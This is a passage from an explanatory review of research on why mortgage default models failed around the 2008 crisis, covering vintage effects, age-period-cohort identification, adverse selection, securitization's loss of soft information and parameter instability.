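To allow for this, Palmer borrows an estimate by John Griffin and co-authors. It implies that without subprime lending, annual price growth would have been 1.4 percentage points lower from 2003 to 2006 and 1.9 points higher from 2007 to 2010. With this milder cycle, the five-year default rate of the 2006 vintage falls only from 35.8% to 33.8%. But the estimate comes from comparing areas with more and less subprime lending, which misses any effect of easy credit that raised prices everywhere, so the true adjustment could be larger.

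Some recorded characteristics were also false. Undisclosed second mortgages became about 10 percentage points more common between 2003 and 2005. Using other researchers' estimates of how much more likely such loans were to fall behind, Palmer calculates that they account for 3% to 4% of the rise in delinquency between vintages. Misreporting may explain another 3% of the rise in defaults by worsening the price cycle. These shares are small, but they cover only the kinds of misreporting that researchers later detected.

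### Why the two studies disagree

Palmer points out that Demyanyk and Van Hemert's data end in 2008. A loan made in mid-2006 reached its seventeenth month around the end of 2007, before most of the fall in house prices. They therefore had little evidence on how borrowers behave in a deep slump.

The studies also define failure differently. Demyanyk and Van Hemert count borrowers who fall 60 days behind, many of whom catch up, whereas Palmer counts foreclosures. In an appendix, Palmer repeats the analysis for borrowers who fall 90 days behind, and the factors that explained 85% of the gap in foreclosures explain only about half of the gap in these delinquencies. The unexplained part also rises with every vintage, as it did for Demyanyk and Van Hemert, and the resemblance is clear when 2003 is the starting point for both studies.

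| Unexplained difference from 2003 loans, prices taken as given | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demyanyk and Van Hemert: 60 days behind, first 17 months | +30% | +41% | +51% | +54% |
| Palmer: 90 days behind, up to April 2013 | +20% | +39% | +54% | +65% |
| Palmer: foreclosure, up to April 2013 | +10% | +21% | +5% | −10% |

The top row compares odds and the other two compare hazards, but the two measures are almost the same for events this rare in any one month. The studies' results are close for missed payments but differ for foreclosures.

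The unexplained decline therefore largely disappears only when the outcome is foreclosure and the data cover the longer period. It persists in Palmer's delinquency results despite the extra years of data, and Demyanyk and Van Hemert still found a rise in foreclosures in the loans' first 17 months. Instrumenting for prices explains little of the disagreement. Palmer's foreclosure results leave a small unexplained decline even when prices are taken as given, and the instrument hardly changes the delinquency results.

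The choice of price measure probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Demyanyk and Van Hemert use the price change since the loan was made, which tracks the borrower's equity, while Palmer uses the change over the past year. When Palmer replaced the recent price change with the current loan-to-value ratio, the share of the foreclosure gap explained fell to 62%. Palmer suggests that recent price falls also discourage buyers, which makes it hard to sell even a house worth more than the debt on it.

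Palmer gives less weight to delinquency because only 17% of the loans that were ever 90 days behind ended in foreclosure. That figure is hard to reconcile with the sample's overall default rate of 24%. Delinquency is also closer than foreclosure to what a lender means by borrower quality. Under the two-trigger account of default, a vintage of weaker borrowers would first have more missed payments, while a fall in prices would mainly increase foreclosures.

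The unexplained rise in missed payments fits that description, though weaker borrowers are not the only possible cause. By 2007 people in difficulty could no longer refinance before falling behind, which would raise delinquency even among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. But this cannot explain why the 2004 loans did worse than the 2003 loans in Demyanyk and Van Hemert's data, because the 2004 loans were tracked no later than May 2006, when subprime lenders were still refinancing freely. An unrecorded change in borrowers, or in how lenders chose them, is a likelier explanation for the difference between those two years' loans, and Kau and colleagues first detect such a change at around the same time.

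## Who chose to borrow: mortgages made from 2000 to 2009

A lender can end up with weaker borrowers without changing its rules, because households decide whether to apply. In *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble* (2016; journal version 2018), Breeden and Canals-Cerdá argue that this happened before the crash, when cautious households left the mortgage market around 2005 as borrowing became more expensive. The remaining applicants, they argue, were riskier in ways that credit scores did not show.

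The data are a random sample of fixed-rate first mortgages made from 2000 to 2009 and followed until 2014. The outcome is whether the borrower fell 60 to 89 days behind on payments. The sample excludes the adjustable-rate loans and second mortgages that many people blame for the crisis. Borrowers' credit scores looked fairly stable, averaging 715 for loans made in 2000–03 and 704 for loans made in 2006.

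### Loan age, calendar date and vintage

If p is the chance that a loan is 60 to 89 days behind in a given month, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F(a) is the effect of the loan's age, G(v) is the effect of its vintage, and H(t) is the effect of the calendar date, which covers everything that happens to all borrowers at once. Demographers use the same model to study death rates by age, calendar year and birth year, and call it an *age-period-cohort* model.

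In Demyanyk and Van Hemert's regression with vintage dummies, the researcher has to list the relevant economic conditions, such as house prices. Here H(t) can take any value in any month, so it also captures shocks that nobody thought to list. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá estimated H(t) separately for each state, and the estimates for Louisiana and Mississippi jump after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although the model contains no information about hurricanes.

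This flexibility creates a problem, because the date is always the vintage plus the age. For example, a loan made in 2006 is three years old in 2009.

### Why the three trends cannot be separated

Suppose an invented lender records these log odds of default, multiplied by 100 and measured from an arbitrary baseline:

| Year the loan was made | One year old | Two years old | Three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
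| 2004 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 2005 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 2006 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

Each vintage is 20 points worse than the one before at the same age. Two explanations fit every number exactly:

| | Bad vintages | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Vintages 2004, 2005, 2006 | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dates 2005 to 2009 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Ages 1, 2, 3 | 30, 50, 60 | 30, 30, 20 |

Both explanations give 100 for the 2006 loans in 2009, the first as 40 + 0 + 60 and the second as 0 + 80 + 20. Under the first, the lender chose steadily worse borrowers, while under the second its borrowers never changed, the economy got steadily worse, and loans became slightly safer with age.

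There are infinitely many such explanations. For any number δ,

F(a) + G(v) + H(t) = [F(a) + δa] + [G(v) + δv] + [H(t) − δt]

because a + v − t is always zero. More loans do not help, since the equation holds for every one of them.

*Modelling time and vintage variability in retail credit portfolios* (Forster and Sudjianto, 2013) shows how much the choice of assumption matters, using seven years of credit card data from 2004 to 2011. Forster and Sudjianto fitted the same model in two statistics programs, R and SAS. By default, SAS makes the effects of the last two vintages equal, while R makes the first and last equal. The resulting graphs look very different but fit the data equally well. Results also varied under their own assumptions. The date effect mostly fell over the seven years when they assumed that risk stops trending with age after 60 months, but mostly rose when they assumed no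 trend in the latest 18 months of vintages.

Changes in slope do not have this problem. If the invented lender's 2006 loans had been at 100, 120 and 130, we would have to add 30 points for that vintage under both explanations, and no choice of δ would remove them. We can therefore tell from the data that one vintage departed from the trend, but not what the trend was.

### The assumption that fixes the trend

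Breeden and Canals-Cerdá assume that H(t) has no net trend between 2000 and 2014. The economy can improve or worsen within that period, but they attribute any steady drift in risk across the whole period to vintage and age.

If worsening economic conditions added 5 points a year to the log odds, the model would instead add those 5 points to each successive vintage. Compared with loans made in 2003, loans made in 2007 would look 20 points worse than they were, which is about 22% higher odds. If conditions were steadily improving, the later vintages would look too good. Conditions plausibly worsened over this period, since unemployment was about 4% in 2000 and the deep recession came in the second half.

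To check the assumption, Breeden and Canals-Cerdá modeled the state date effects with economic variables and found they did not need a time trend. This gives the assumption some support, but it relies on those variables measuring everything important. If something unmeasured had steadily raised risk, the model would already have moved that trend out of H(t), so the check could not detect it.

Estimating H(t) by state helps with local shocks. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) prove that if measured shocks affect groups such as states differently, those differences can separate the shocks from changes in vintages. They add that vintage effects absorb any unmeasured shock common to all groups.

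An explicit assumption is still better than leaving the choice to the fitting method. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's method favors functions that change gradually, and that preference alone is enough to select a trend. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, tested this kind of method on artificial data with known trends. The method recovered the trends well in 10 of 13 cases and made the cohort trend too flat in the other three. Forster and Sudjianto also advise against placing the assumption on vintages, because analysts usually know least about them. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá place theirs on dates.

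Their main finding does not depend on the trend alone. Vintage risk was low in 2003, peaked in 2007 and had fallen by 2009. A different δ would tilt this series and change the height of the peak, but it could not turn a straight line into a peak.

### What the recorded characteristics leave unexplained

In a second step, Breeden and Canals-Cerdá kept the age and date effects fixed and fitted a model to individual loans. The model included credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio, documentation, purpose and several other characteristics, plus a separate effect for each quarterly vintage. Credit score was a strong predictor. The odds of falling behind for borrowers with scores of 740 to 780 were about 7% of the odds for borrowers with scores below 540.

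Controlling for recorded changes in lending made the swings in the vintage effects about half as large. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá therefore conclude that these changes explain only half of the variation in risk between vintages. The figure comes from comparing the size of the swings, so it is rougher than the decompositions in the subprime studies.

The remaining cycle looked nearly the same for subprime, prime and "superprime" borrowers, and for purchases and refinancings. This counts against any explanation confined to subprime lenders. It is less useful for identifying the right explanation, because a mistaken trend would also affect every group in the same way.

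### What the loan officers reported

The Federal Reserve regularly asks senior loan officers whether their banks are tightening or loosening standards and whether demand for loans is growing. If standards caused the unexplained risk, vintages made while banks were tightening should be safer, so tightening and risk should be negatively correlated. *Macroeconomic Adverse Selection* (Breeden, 2011) had already made this comparison for earlier loans, using vintage effects estimated from data up to the end of 2006.

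| Correlation with vintage risk | Banks tightening standards | Banks reporting stronger demand |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of 1990–2005 | −0.06 | about −0.8 |
| Loans of 1999–2005 only | −0.62 | about −0.8 |
| Loans of 2000–2009 | +0.41 ± 0.38 | −0.69 ± 0.30 |

Stronger demand was correlated with safer vintages in every period, but the results for lending standards were inconsistent. Breeden emphasized that their correlation with vintage risk was near zero over the full period, but for 1999–2005 it was sizable and had the expected sign. Breeden also noted that loan officers reported only slight loosening in 2004 and 2005, while the quality of new loans was falling fast.

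Banks in the survey report changes in their standards, not how strict those standards are, so a bank that had been lax for years and had just begun to tighten would report tightening while its loans were still bad. The positive correlation for 2000–2009 therefore does not mean that tightening made loans riskier. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá add that their model may already account for changes in standards through the recorded characteristics.

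Mortgage rates seem to drive demand, which tended to be strong when rates had fallen over the previous 24 months and weak when they had risen (correlation −0.56). Vintage risk tracked the same changes in rates. In the 2011 study, changes in rates and house prices together accounted for about 80% of its variation.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The loans of 2000 to 2009 cover roughly one boom and bust, and any two series that move slowly through a single cycle are likely to be correlated. The 2011 study is better because it covers three cycles in loan quality, but Breeden chose the time lags that fitted best. The trend problem also applies here, because changing the trend in the vintage effects would change their correlation with any other series that has a trend.

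The role of house prices is less clear. Breeden suggested in 2011 that cautious buyers stay away when prices rise very fast, but the estimated effect of rising prices was not statistically significant. In the later study, demand was higher when prices were rising.

### How a cautious minority could change the pool

Breeden and Canals-Cerdá call their explanation *macroeconomic adverse selection*. Adverse selection usually means that a lender with poor terms loses its best customers to competitors, but here the best customers leave the market altogether.

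Suppose 100 people with a credit score of 700 take out mortgages when rates are low. Sixty are cautious and default at 2%, while the other 40 default at 8%, so the overall default rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.4%. Then rates rise and half of the cautious borrowers decide to wait. The default rate among the remaining 70 is (30 × 2% + 40 × 8%) / 70 = 5.4%. No lender has loosened its standards, every score is still 700, and no individual has become riskier. But the lender doesn't record how cautious borrowers are, so the higher default rate looks like concept drift.

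However, the *number* of defaults falls from 4.4 to 3.8. Cautious households staying out of the market can explain a vintage's high default rate, but not a rise in the number of defaults, which also requires lenders to make more loans to risky borrowers. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá accept this, and write that lenders "went deeply into that pool" just as cautious borrowers were leaving. Loose lending is therefore still part of the explanation, along with self-selection.

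Nobody has observed the cautious households directly. In *A Theory of Borrowers*, Breeden (2024) calls them "value shoppers", people who wait for a good price, and concedes that credit bureau data cannot identify them. Lenders also rarely have hard data on the cause of adverse selection, because they cannot see the good borrowers who went elsewhere.

### Lenders, fraud and house prices

The model omits several things that lenders could have changed. Its loan-to-value ratio counts only the first mortgage. The average ratio fell from 72% for loans made in 2000–03 to 66% for those made in 2006, but lending may not have become safer. Second mortgages became much more common in subprime lending over those years, and if the same happened among these loans, the extra debt would appear as a vintage effect. Documentation is also missing for 57% of the 2006 loans.

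Breeden and Leonova (2023), in *Macroeconomic Adverse Selection in Machine Learning Models of Credit Risk*, tested whether car lenders knew something that the loan records left out. A lender may charge more when it has unrecorded reasons for concern, so they added to their model the gap between each loan's interest rate and the lender's average for that vintage. This changed the vintage effects by about 10% of default risk, which was small compared with the effects themselves. But the test cannot detect a lender becoming less careful with all borrowers, because subtracting the average rate removes any change common to the whole vintage.

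Fraud probably explains some of the risk too. Borrowers who said they would not live in the house had about 10% lower odds of falling behind than similar borrowers who said they would. Yet research that Breeden and Canals-Cerdá cite found that property investors defaulted more often after the crash. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that some of the riskiest investors claimed they would live in the house. Palmer found that undisclosed second mortgages explained little of the rise in subprime delinquency, though other false statements would add to the share that fraud explains. More fraud during the boom would also not explain the similar cycles in loan quality in the 1990s.

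House prices are a bigger problem, because H(t) has the same value for every loan in a state on a given date, but a fall in prices affects some vintages more than others. Suppose a house sells for $200,000 in 2003, would sell for $280,000 in 2006, and is worth $210,000 in 2009. One buyer purchases it in 2003 and another purchases an identical house in the same state in 2006, each borrowing 80% of the price. In 2009 the first buyer owes at most $160,000, or 76% of the house's value, while the second owes up to $224,000, or 107%. Both loans have the same original loan-to-value ratio and the same H(t), yet only the 2006 buyer has negative equity. The model can account for the difference only through the vintage effect.

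Breeden and Canals-Cerdá also describe an updated loan-to-value ratio, which would capture much of this. But the "half" comes from their comparison of vintage effects before and after adjustment, which appears to use characteristics from when the loan was made. Palmer found that house prices explained most of the gap in foreclosures between subprime vintages, so a good part of the unexplained half is probably a price effect.

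Falling house prices are unlikely to explain all of the rise in vintage risk. The data in Breeden's 2011 study end in 2006, before most of the national fall in prices, but already show vintage risk rising in 2004 and 2005. Slower price growth could have contributed to that rise, because the newest borrowers had gained the least equity, but large-scale negative equity could not have.

The car loan study has the same weakness. Breeden and Leonova analyzed 1.2 million loans from 26 lenders and found that unexplained risk rose sharply for loans made from February 2021 onward. The rise remained when they used neural networks and boosted decision trees, which can find complicated patterns, so an overly simple formula did not cause it. Breeden and Leonova suggest that rapidly rising car prices, and later rising interest rates, drove value shoppers away. But car prices fell in the second half of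 2022, so people who had bought near the peak may simply have owed more than their cars were worth.

### Borrowers who leave by refinancing

Refinancing could produce the correlation with mortgage rates even if the same kinds of people applied every year. Mortgage rates were around 8% in 2000 and below 6% in 2003, so many borrowers from 2000 had good reason to refinance. The stronger borrowers could do so most easily, which left the weaker ones in the 2000 vintage. Borrowers from 2003 already had low rates and less to gain from refinancing, so more of the strong ones stayed. Vintages made after a rise in rates would then look riskier because more of their strong borrowers had later left.

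Breeden made a similar point in 2024. Among the safest borrowers, he argued, risk keeps rising with loan age because the most capable ones repay early. The age effect captures this for the average vintage, but differences between vintages go into G(v). Neither step of Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's model includes a measure of early repayment. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare vintages in their first year, before many people have refinanced.

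*Credit Cycle and Adverse Selection Effects in Consumer Credit Markets* (Calem, Cannon and Nakamura, 2011) does control for early repayment. It studies home-equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their houses up to a limit, as they would on a credit card. The data are records from three of the largest US lenders from January 2002 to August 2007. The model of delinquency includes the share of accounts opened at the same time, in the same region, that had since closed. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the remaining borrowers' estimated hazard of falling 60 days behind was about 27% higher for lines that banks sold directly and 8% higher for those sold through wholesale channels. Leaving early repayment out of a model can therefore change its results substantially.

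### Borrowing before bad times

Calem and colleagues studied who borrows when people expect to lose their jobs. Standard economic theory predicts that worried households will spend and borrow less. But a household that fears losing access to credit might borrow while it still can and keep the cash.

Across 841 counties, lenders opened more credit lines when local unemployment was about to rise over the next 12 months, and the new borrowers had lower credit scores. Scores were also lower when regional consumer confidence was low. The differences were small. A typical swing in confidence moved the average score by 1.3 points, and a typical change in future unemployment moved it by 0.4 points. Because lenders recorded the scores, these differences are population drift.

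They then looked for hidden differences by following individual accounts, controlling for credit score, debt, how much of the credit line the borrower had used, and later changes in house prices and interest rates. Each additional percentage point of local unemployment when the account opened was associated with a 3% to 4% higher hazard of falling 60 days behind on payments. Low consumer confidence at opening also predicted more delinquency.

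Calem and colleagues interpret this as riskier people choosing to borrow when times look bad. Part of it may instead be bad luck after borrowing, because high local unemployment tends to persist and the main model does not include unemployment after the account opens. A second version adds the change in unemployment over the following year, which strongly predicts delinquency. That could mean borrowers foresaw trouble, or just that people who lost their jobs missed payments. The lower credit scores are better evidence of self-selection, because lenders recorded them before the later job losses.

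The study supports the idea that the mix of applicants changes with economic expectations, partly in ways that lenders cannot see. It gives weaker support to Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's account of the mortgage boom, in which cautious households stayed away, because Calem and colleagues describe worried households rushing to borrow. A credit line is also a natural source of emergency cash, but few people buy a house because they expect to lose their job.

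## Models fitted before securitization spread

Lenders as well as borrowers may have changed the mix of loans in unrecorded ways. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that lenders who sold their loans stopped considering anything the buyers could not see. Borrowers with the same recorded characteristics then became riskier, and default models fitted to older loans predicted too few defaults. An earlier version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) sets out the theory and tests in detail.

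### Why a lender might stop checking

Rajan and colleagues distinguish *hard information*, such as a credit score, from *soft information*, which an outsider cannot verify. A loan officer may sense that an applicant's job is at risk, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

Checking such things costs money. Suppose that one in ten applicants with a certain credit score and loan-to-value ratio will cost whoever holds the loan $20,000, and that a loan officer can identify them with checks that cost $500 per applicant. For every ten applicants, a lender that keeps all its loans spends $5,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss. If the lender sells 90% of its loans, and investors pay the same price for every loan with the same paperwork, the checks still cost $5,000 but save the lender only $2,000 on average. Checking is profitable only if the lender keeps more than a quarter of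 its loans.

The formal model in the 2009 version has similar thresholds. Lenders collect soft information when they sell few loans and stop when they sell enough of them. Investors then expect unchecked loans and pay less for them, but the lower price doesn't restore the incentive to check, because a lender cannot prove that it did.

The theory also predicts that a default model fitted to older data should keep working for borrowers with high scores and large down payments, but predict too few defaults for those with low scores and small down payments. Lenders approve applicants with excellent paperwork and reject those with terrible paperwork whether or not they plan to sell the loans. Soft information matters for the doubtful cases in between, and the doubtful applicants who receive loans are the borrowers with low scores and small down payments.

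### Interest rates and reported characteristics

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on about 2.9 million subprime home-purchase loans made from 1997 to 2006. The share of new subprime loans that were securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85% over those years. Investors had bought every loan in the data, and the records did not show what share of their loans individual lenders sold. Most of the tests therefore compare earlier loans with later ones, rather than loans lenders sold with loans they kept.

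If lenders rely on soft information, two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different interest rates. For each year, Rajan and colleagues fitted the regression

interest rate = a + b × credit score + c × loan-to-value ratio + error

and recorded its R², the share of the variation in interest rates that the two characteristics explain. It rose from 3% in 1997 to 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. A loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher went with an interest rate 0.3 percentage points higher in 1997 and about 1.2 points higher in 2006.

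Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, which suggests that R² rose partly because lenders neglected other information, and not only because they had learned to use scores better. The standard deviation of these rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores of 500 to 599, and by about 0.05 points for higher scores. This mostly fits the theory's prediction that soft information mattered most for weak borrowers, but the decline was faster at scores in the 730s than in the 630s.

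The published version adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. When a loan officer's private doubts affect the rate, the rate contains information that the credit score does not. It loses that information once lenders set rates from the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio alone.

### Forecasts from the loans of 1997 to 2000

For the main test, Rajan and colleagues used loans made from 1997 to 2000 to fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs were the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, documentation and whether the borrower would owe a penalty for repaying early. They then used the model to predict how many later loans would default within 24 months.

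| Year the loan was made | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The model predicted too few defaults every year, and the error grew as securitization spread. The error was already large for loans made in 2004, even though national house prices were higher two years later.

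However, the predicted default rate also halved between the 2001 and 2004 loans, and falling market interest rates probably explain much of that. The model treats a lower rate as a sign of a safer borrower, as do the models of Gerardi and colleagues and of Demyanyk and Van Hemert. In Demyanyk and Van Hemert's data, the average subprime rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between those two years. With the coefficients that Rajan and colleagues report, a fall of that size cuts the predicted odds of default by about 40%. Without it, the prediction for the 2004 loans would be nearer 10% than 6%. This rough correction is probably too big, because lower payments are also easier to afford, but it still leaves an error of around four points, about half the original.

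As the theory predicts, the errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans made in 2006, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, compared with 0.9 percentage points among loans made in 2001. A loan-to-value ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with an error about 2 percentage points larger in 2006 and 0.5 larger in 2001.

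Almost any general rise in risk would produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. For example, doubling everyone's default rate adds the most percentage points for the riskiest borrowers, even if lenders check applicants as before. The same problem applies to the gaps between credit-score groups.

### Loans with and without full documentation

A better test compares fully documented loans with loans made in the same year with little or no documentation. A borrower with full documentation has proved income and assets, so the lender needs less soft information. If lenders stopped collecting soft information, forecasts should be wrong mainly for loans with little or no documentation.

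Rajan and colleagues fitted a separate model to each kind of loan. This time they used a *rolling window*, in which the model for each year uses all earlier loans back to 1997.

| Year the loan was made | Error, low documentation (points) | Error, full documentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

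From 2003 on, the errors were significantly larger for loans with low documentation than for those with full documentation. The two groups of borrowers lived in much the same places. Rajan and colleagues found that 82% of the zip codes in the top quarter for number of low-documentation loans were also in the top quarter for full-documentation loans. Local house prices and unemployment can't easily explain the gap, then, unless borrowers with low documentation were more sensitive to them.

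For loans made in 2001 and 2002, the prediction errors did not differ significantly between low-documentation and full-documentation loans. Lost soft information should have affected low-documentation loans more, so these early errors probably have another cause, such as the rise in unemployment after 2000. Securitization explains the widening gap after 2002 more plausibly than it explains the whole series of errors.

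The gap also doesn't show that lenders had changed how they treated honest applicants. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil studied loans from one large mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008, and found that unrecorded differences between borrowers accounted for the higher delinquency of low-documentation loans. About half of this effect may have come from borrowers who overstated their income. Careful lenders might have caught some of them, so the effects of false statements and weaker screening are hard to separate. But if false statements became more common, borrowers and brokers had changed as well as lenders.

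### A placebo test

Rajan and colleagues also ran the test on years in which their theory predicts no failure. They fitted one model to low-documentation loans made from 1997 to 1998 and another to those made from 1997 to 1999, then used each to predict defaults among the next year's loans.

The predictions were 0.9 percentage points too low for the 1999 loans, of which 11.0% defaulted, and 1.0 point too low for the 2000 loans, of which 11.9% defaulted. Rajan and colleagues report that neither error differed significantly from zero or varied significantly with credit score or loan-to-value ratio. For loans with full documentation, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000.

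These results show that this kind of model does not always fail a year later. They are less useful for explaining what went wrong afterwards, because securitization was only one of many things that changed after 2000. A placebo test on years when house prices fell but securitization stayed low would have been more informative, but subprime lending has no such years.

### Newer data and actual house prices

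The errors shrink a great deal when the model is fitted to newer data and includes house price growth, which Rajan and colleagues measured in each state over the two years after the loan was made.

| Model | Error, 2005 loans (points) | Error, 2006 loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans of 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted to all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Fitted to all earlier loans, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

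Rajan and colleagues say that about half of the error in the second row remains once the model includes prices. The shares are 59% for the 2005 loans and 40% for the 2006 loans. The final model removes about three quarters of the first row's 2006 error, and the remaining error equals 18% of the defaults that occurred.

Nobody could have used this final model at the time, because the future path of prices and many of the outcomes were still unknown. A lender had to wait until December 2007 to learn whether a loan made in December 2005 defaulted within 24 months, but the model for the 2006 loans already includes that outcome. An error that persists despite this extra information is better evidence that the relation changed than the much larger errors in the first row.

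Even so, it may partly reflect the measure of house prices. A statewide average hides the steeper price falls in the worst-hit cities, and the earlier loans contained few examples of falling prices from which to estimate their effect. Rajan and colleagues found that errors remained larger for low-documentation loans even when the model included house prices. The crude price measure less easily explains that difference.

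### Other reasons for riskier loans

Securitization could have made loans riskier without any loss of soft information, because selling loans gives lenders cheaper funding, which makes it profitable to lend to riskier people. Rajan and colleagues reply that lenders would then have charged those people more, so interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score should have spread out, but they became more alike.

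Borrowers might also have manipulated their credit scores. If they did, their scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among those with low scores and little documentation. In a separate set of loan records, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, and documentation made no difference.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, whom Rajan and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They compared groups of loans with similar risk characteristics but different chances of being sold, and found more defaults in the group that lenders could sell more easily. This method controls for anything that affected all borrowers in the same year, which a comparison of loans from 2000 and 2006 cannot do.

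### The Lucas critique

A pattern in past data can break down when people change their behavior, and they may change it because someone has begun to rely on the pattern. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976 about the models governments used to choose economic policies.

A bank might notice that applicants who have lived at one address for five years rarely default, and start approving them automatically. The rule worked in the old data because nobody was trying to satisfy it. Now people who want a loan have a reason to claim five years at their address, and loan officers have less reason to ask about anything else.

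Rating agencies and investors judged loans by their credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, so lenders could profit by making loans that looked good on those measures and ignoring everything else. Rajan and colleagues emphasize the growth of securitization, which would have weakened lenders' incentives to screen borrowers even if investors had used no statistical model. Models that relied only on hard information probably made the problem worse.

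Rajan and colleagues argue that a longer history can make forecasts worse by mixing loans from before and after a regime change. Gerardi and colleagues had a version of this problem with their data from 1990–2004. However, a shorter history may contain no fall in house prices.

The Basel II rules required banks to hold more capital against riskier loans and allowed them to measure that risk partly with default models. Rajan and colleagues warn that such rules give banks and lenders an incentive to find loans whose risk the model understates. They recommend extra caution after a regime change, until enough new defaults have accumulated to refit the model.

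Some users of these models seem to have been slow to notice the change. The safest bonds in a mortgage pool carry a AAA rating because other investors absorb the first losses, which gives those bonds a cushion. If rating agencies had foreseen which of the 2005 and 2006 pools would do worst, they should have required a larger cushion in those pools. Rajan and colleagues found little relation between the size of the cushion and the default model's error. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

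*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) rejects the popular story that industry insiders deceived uninformed investors. According to TheMoneyIllusion's *Mistakes were made*, the facts it cites include that selling loans to investors was not new and that mortgage investors had a lot of information. Both facts are compatible with the theory of Rajan and colleagues, which needs the share of loans sold to rise and assumes that investors understand lenders' incentives. They do count against blaming the whole crisis on securitization.

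### Models fitted to the loans of 2003

In a second study, *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, An, Deng and colleagues (2012) fitted default models to subprime loans from 2003, when lenders were already securitizing heavily, and applied them to loans from 2006. Even using the actual changes in house prices, the models could predict over 40% fewer defaults than occurred.

An and colleagues attribute this miss to *parameter instability*, meaning that the coefficients linking borrowers' characteristics to default had changed. They also calculated the effect of a wrong house price forecast, which made the miss larger but added less to it than the change in coefficients did. Gerardi and colleagues put more emphasis on the price forecast. They thought analysts had understood how foreclosures respond to prices and had mainly failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

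The disagreement may be smaller than it appears. House prices rose strongly for most borrowers who took out loans in 2003, so a model fitted to the first years of those loans, like Gerardi and colleagues', had to extrapolate to negative equity. If it extrapolated badly, its coefficients would appear to have changed even if borrowers with a given amount of equity behaved exactly as before.

### Testing whether coefficients have changed

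The simplest test fits the same model to two periods and compares each coefficient. If b₁ and b₂ are the estimates and se₁ and se₂ are their standard errors, which measure sampling uncertainty, the test statistic is

z = (b₂ − b₁) / √(se₁² + se₂²)

A z value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but with hundreds of thousands of loans, even a trivial change will fall outside that range. In the interest-rate regressions of Rajan and colleagues, the coefficient on the credit score went from −0.012 for 2003 loans to −0.010 for 2004 loans, each with a standard error of 0.0001. The z value for this change is about 14, yet it only means that a borrower with a score 100 points higher paid an interest rate 1.0 percentage points lower on 2004 loans, compared with 1.2 points lower on 2003 loans.

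Leow and Crook (2013), in *Investigating the Stability of Survival Model Parameter Estimates for Probability of Default*, applied similar tests to credit cards from a major UK bank. They fitted one model to accounts opened before the 2008 crisis and another to accounts opened afterwards, and found that the two sets of coefficients were statistically different. Coefficients can therefore change in credit card models too, even though house prices and the sale of subprime loans play no direct part in them. But the test doesn't identify the cause, since the bank's customers and the economy had both changed.

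Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that the effect of the loan-to-value ratio on mortgage credit risk more than tripled between the 2001 and 2006 vintages. Kiefer and Mayock estimated the effect for a broader range of US mortgages in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020). Among home-purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with ratios above 99% were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than similar borrowers with ratios below 60%. For loans made in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

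Part of that drop reflects the fall in the average default rate from 11.8% to 1.8%. But the effect also shrank relative to that average, from about 1.5 times the default rate in 2007 to half of it in 2016, so a small down payment had become less important compared with other risks. If high loan-to-value ratios are dangerous mainly when house prices fall, this could have happened without any change in lenders' screening.

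### Concept drift caused by a change in who gets loans

If Rajan and colleagues are right, lenders had started approving people they would once have rejected, and this change appears in the records as concept drift, though it would be population drift for a lender that had recorded its loan officers' doubts about applicants.

If cautious households left the market, as Breeden and Canals-Cerdá suggest, the records would look the same as if lenders' staff had stopped checking applicants, but the remedies differ. A lender whose staff have stopped checking can make them start again. If cautious people have stopped applying, better checks will help only if they can identify the risky applicants who remain. Refitting the model to recent loans would correct the predicted default rate in both cases, but would not restore the missing information about individual borrowers.

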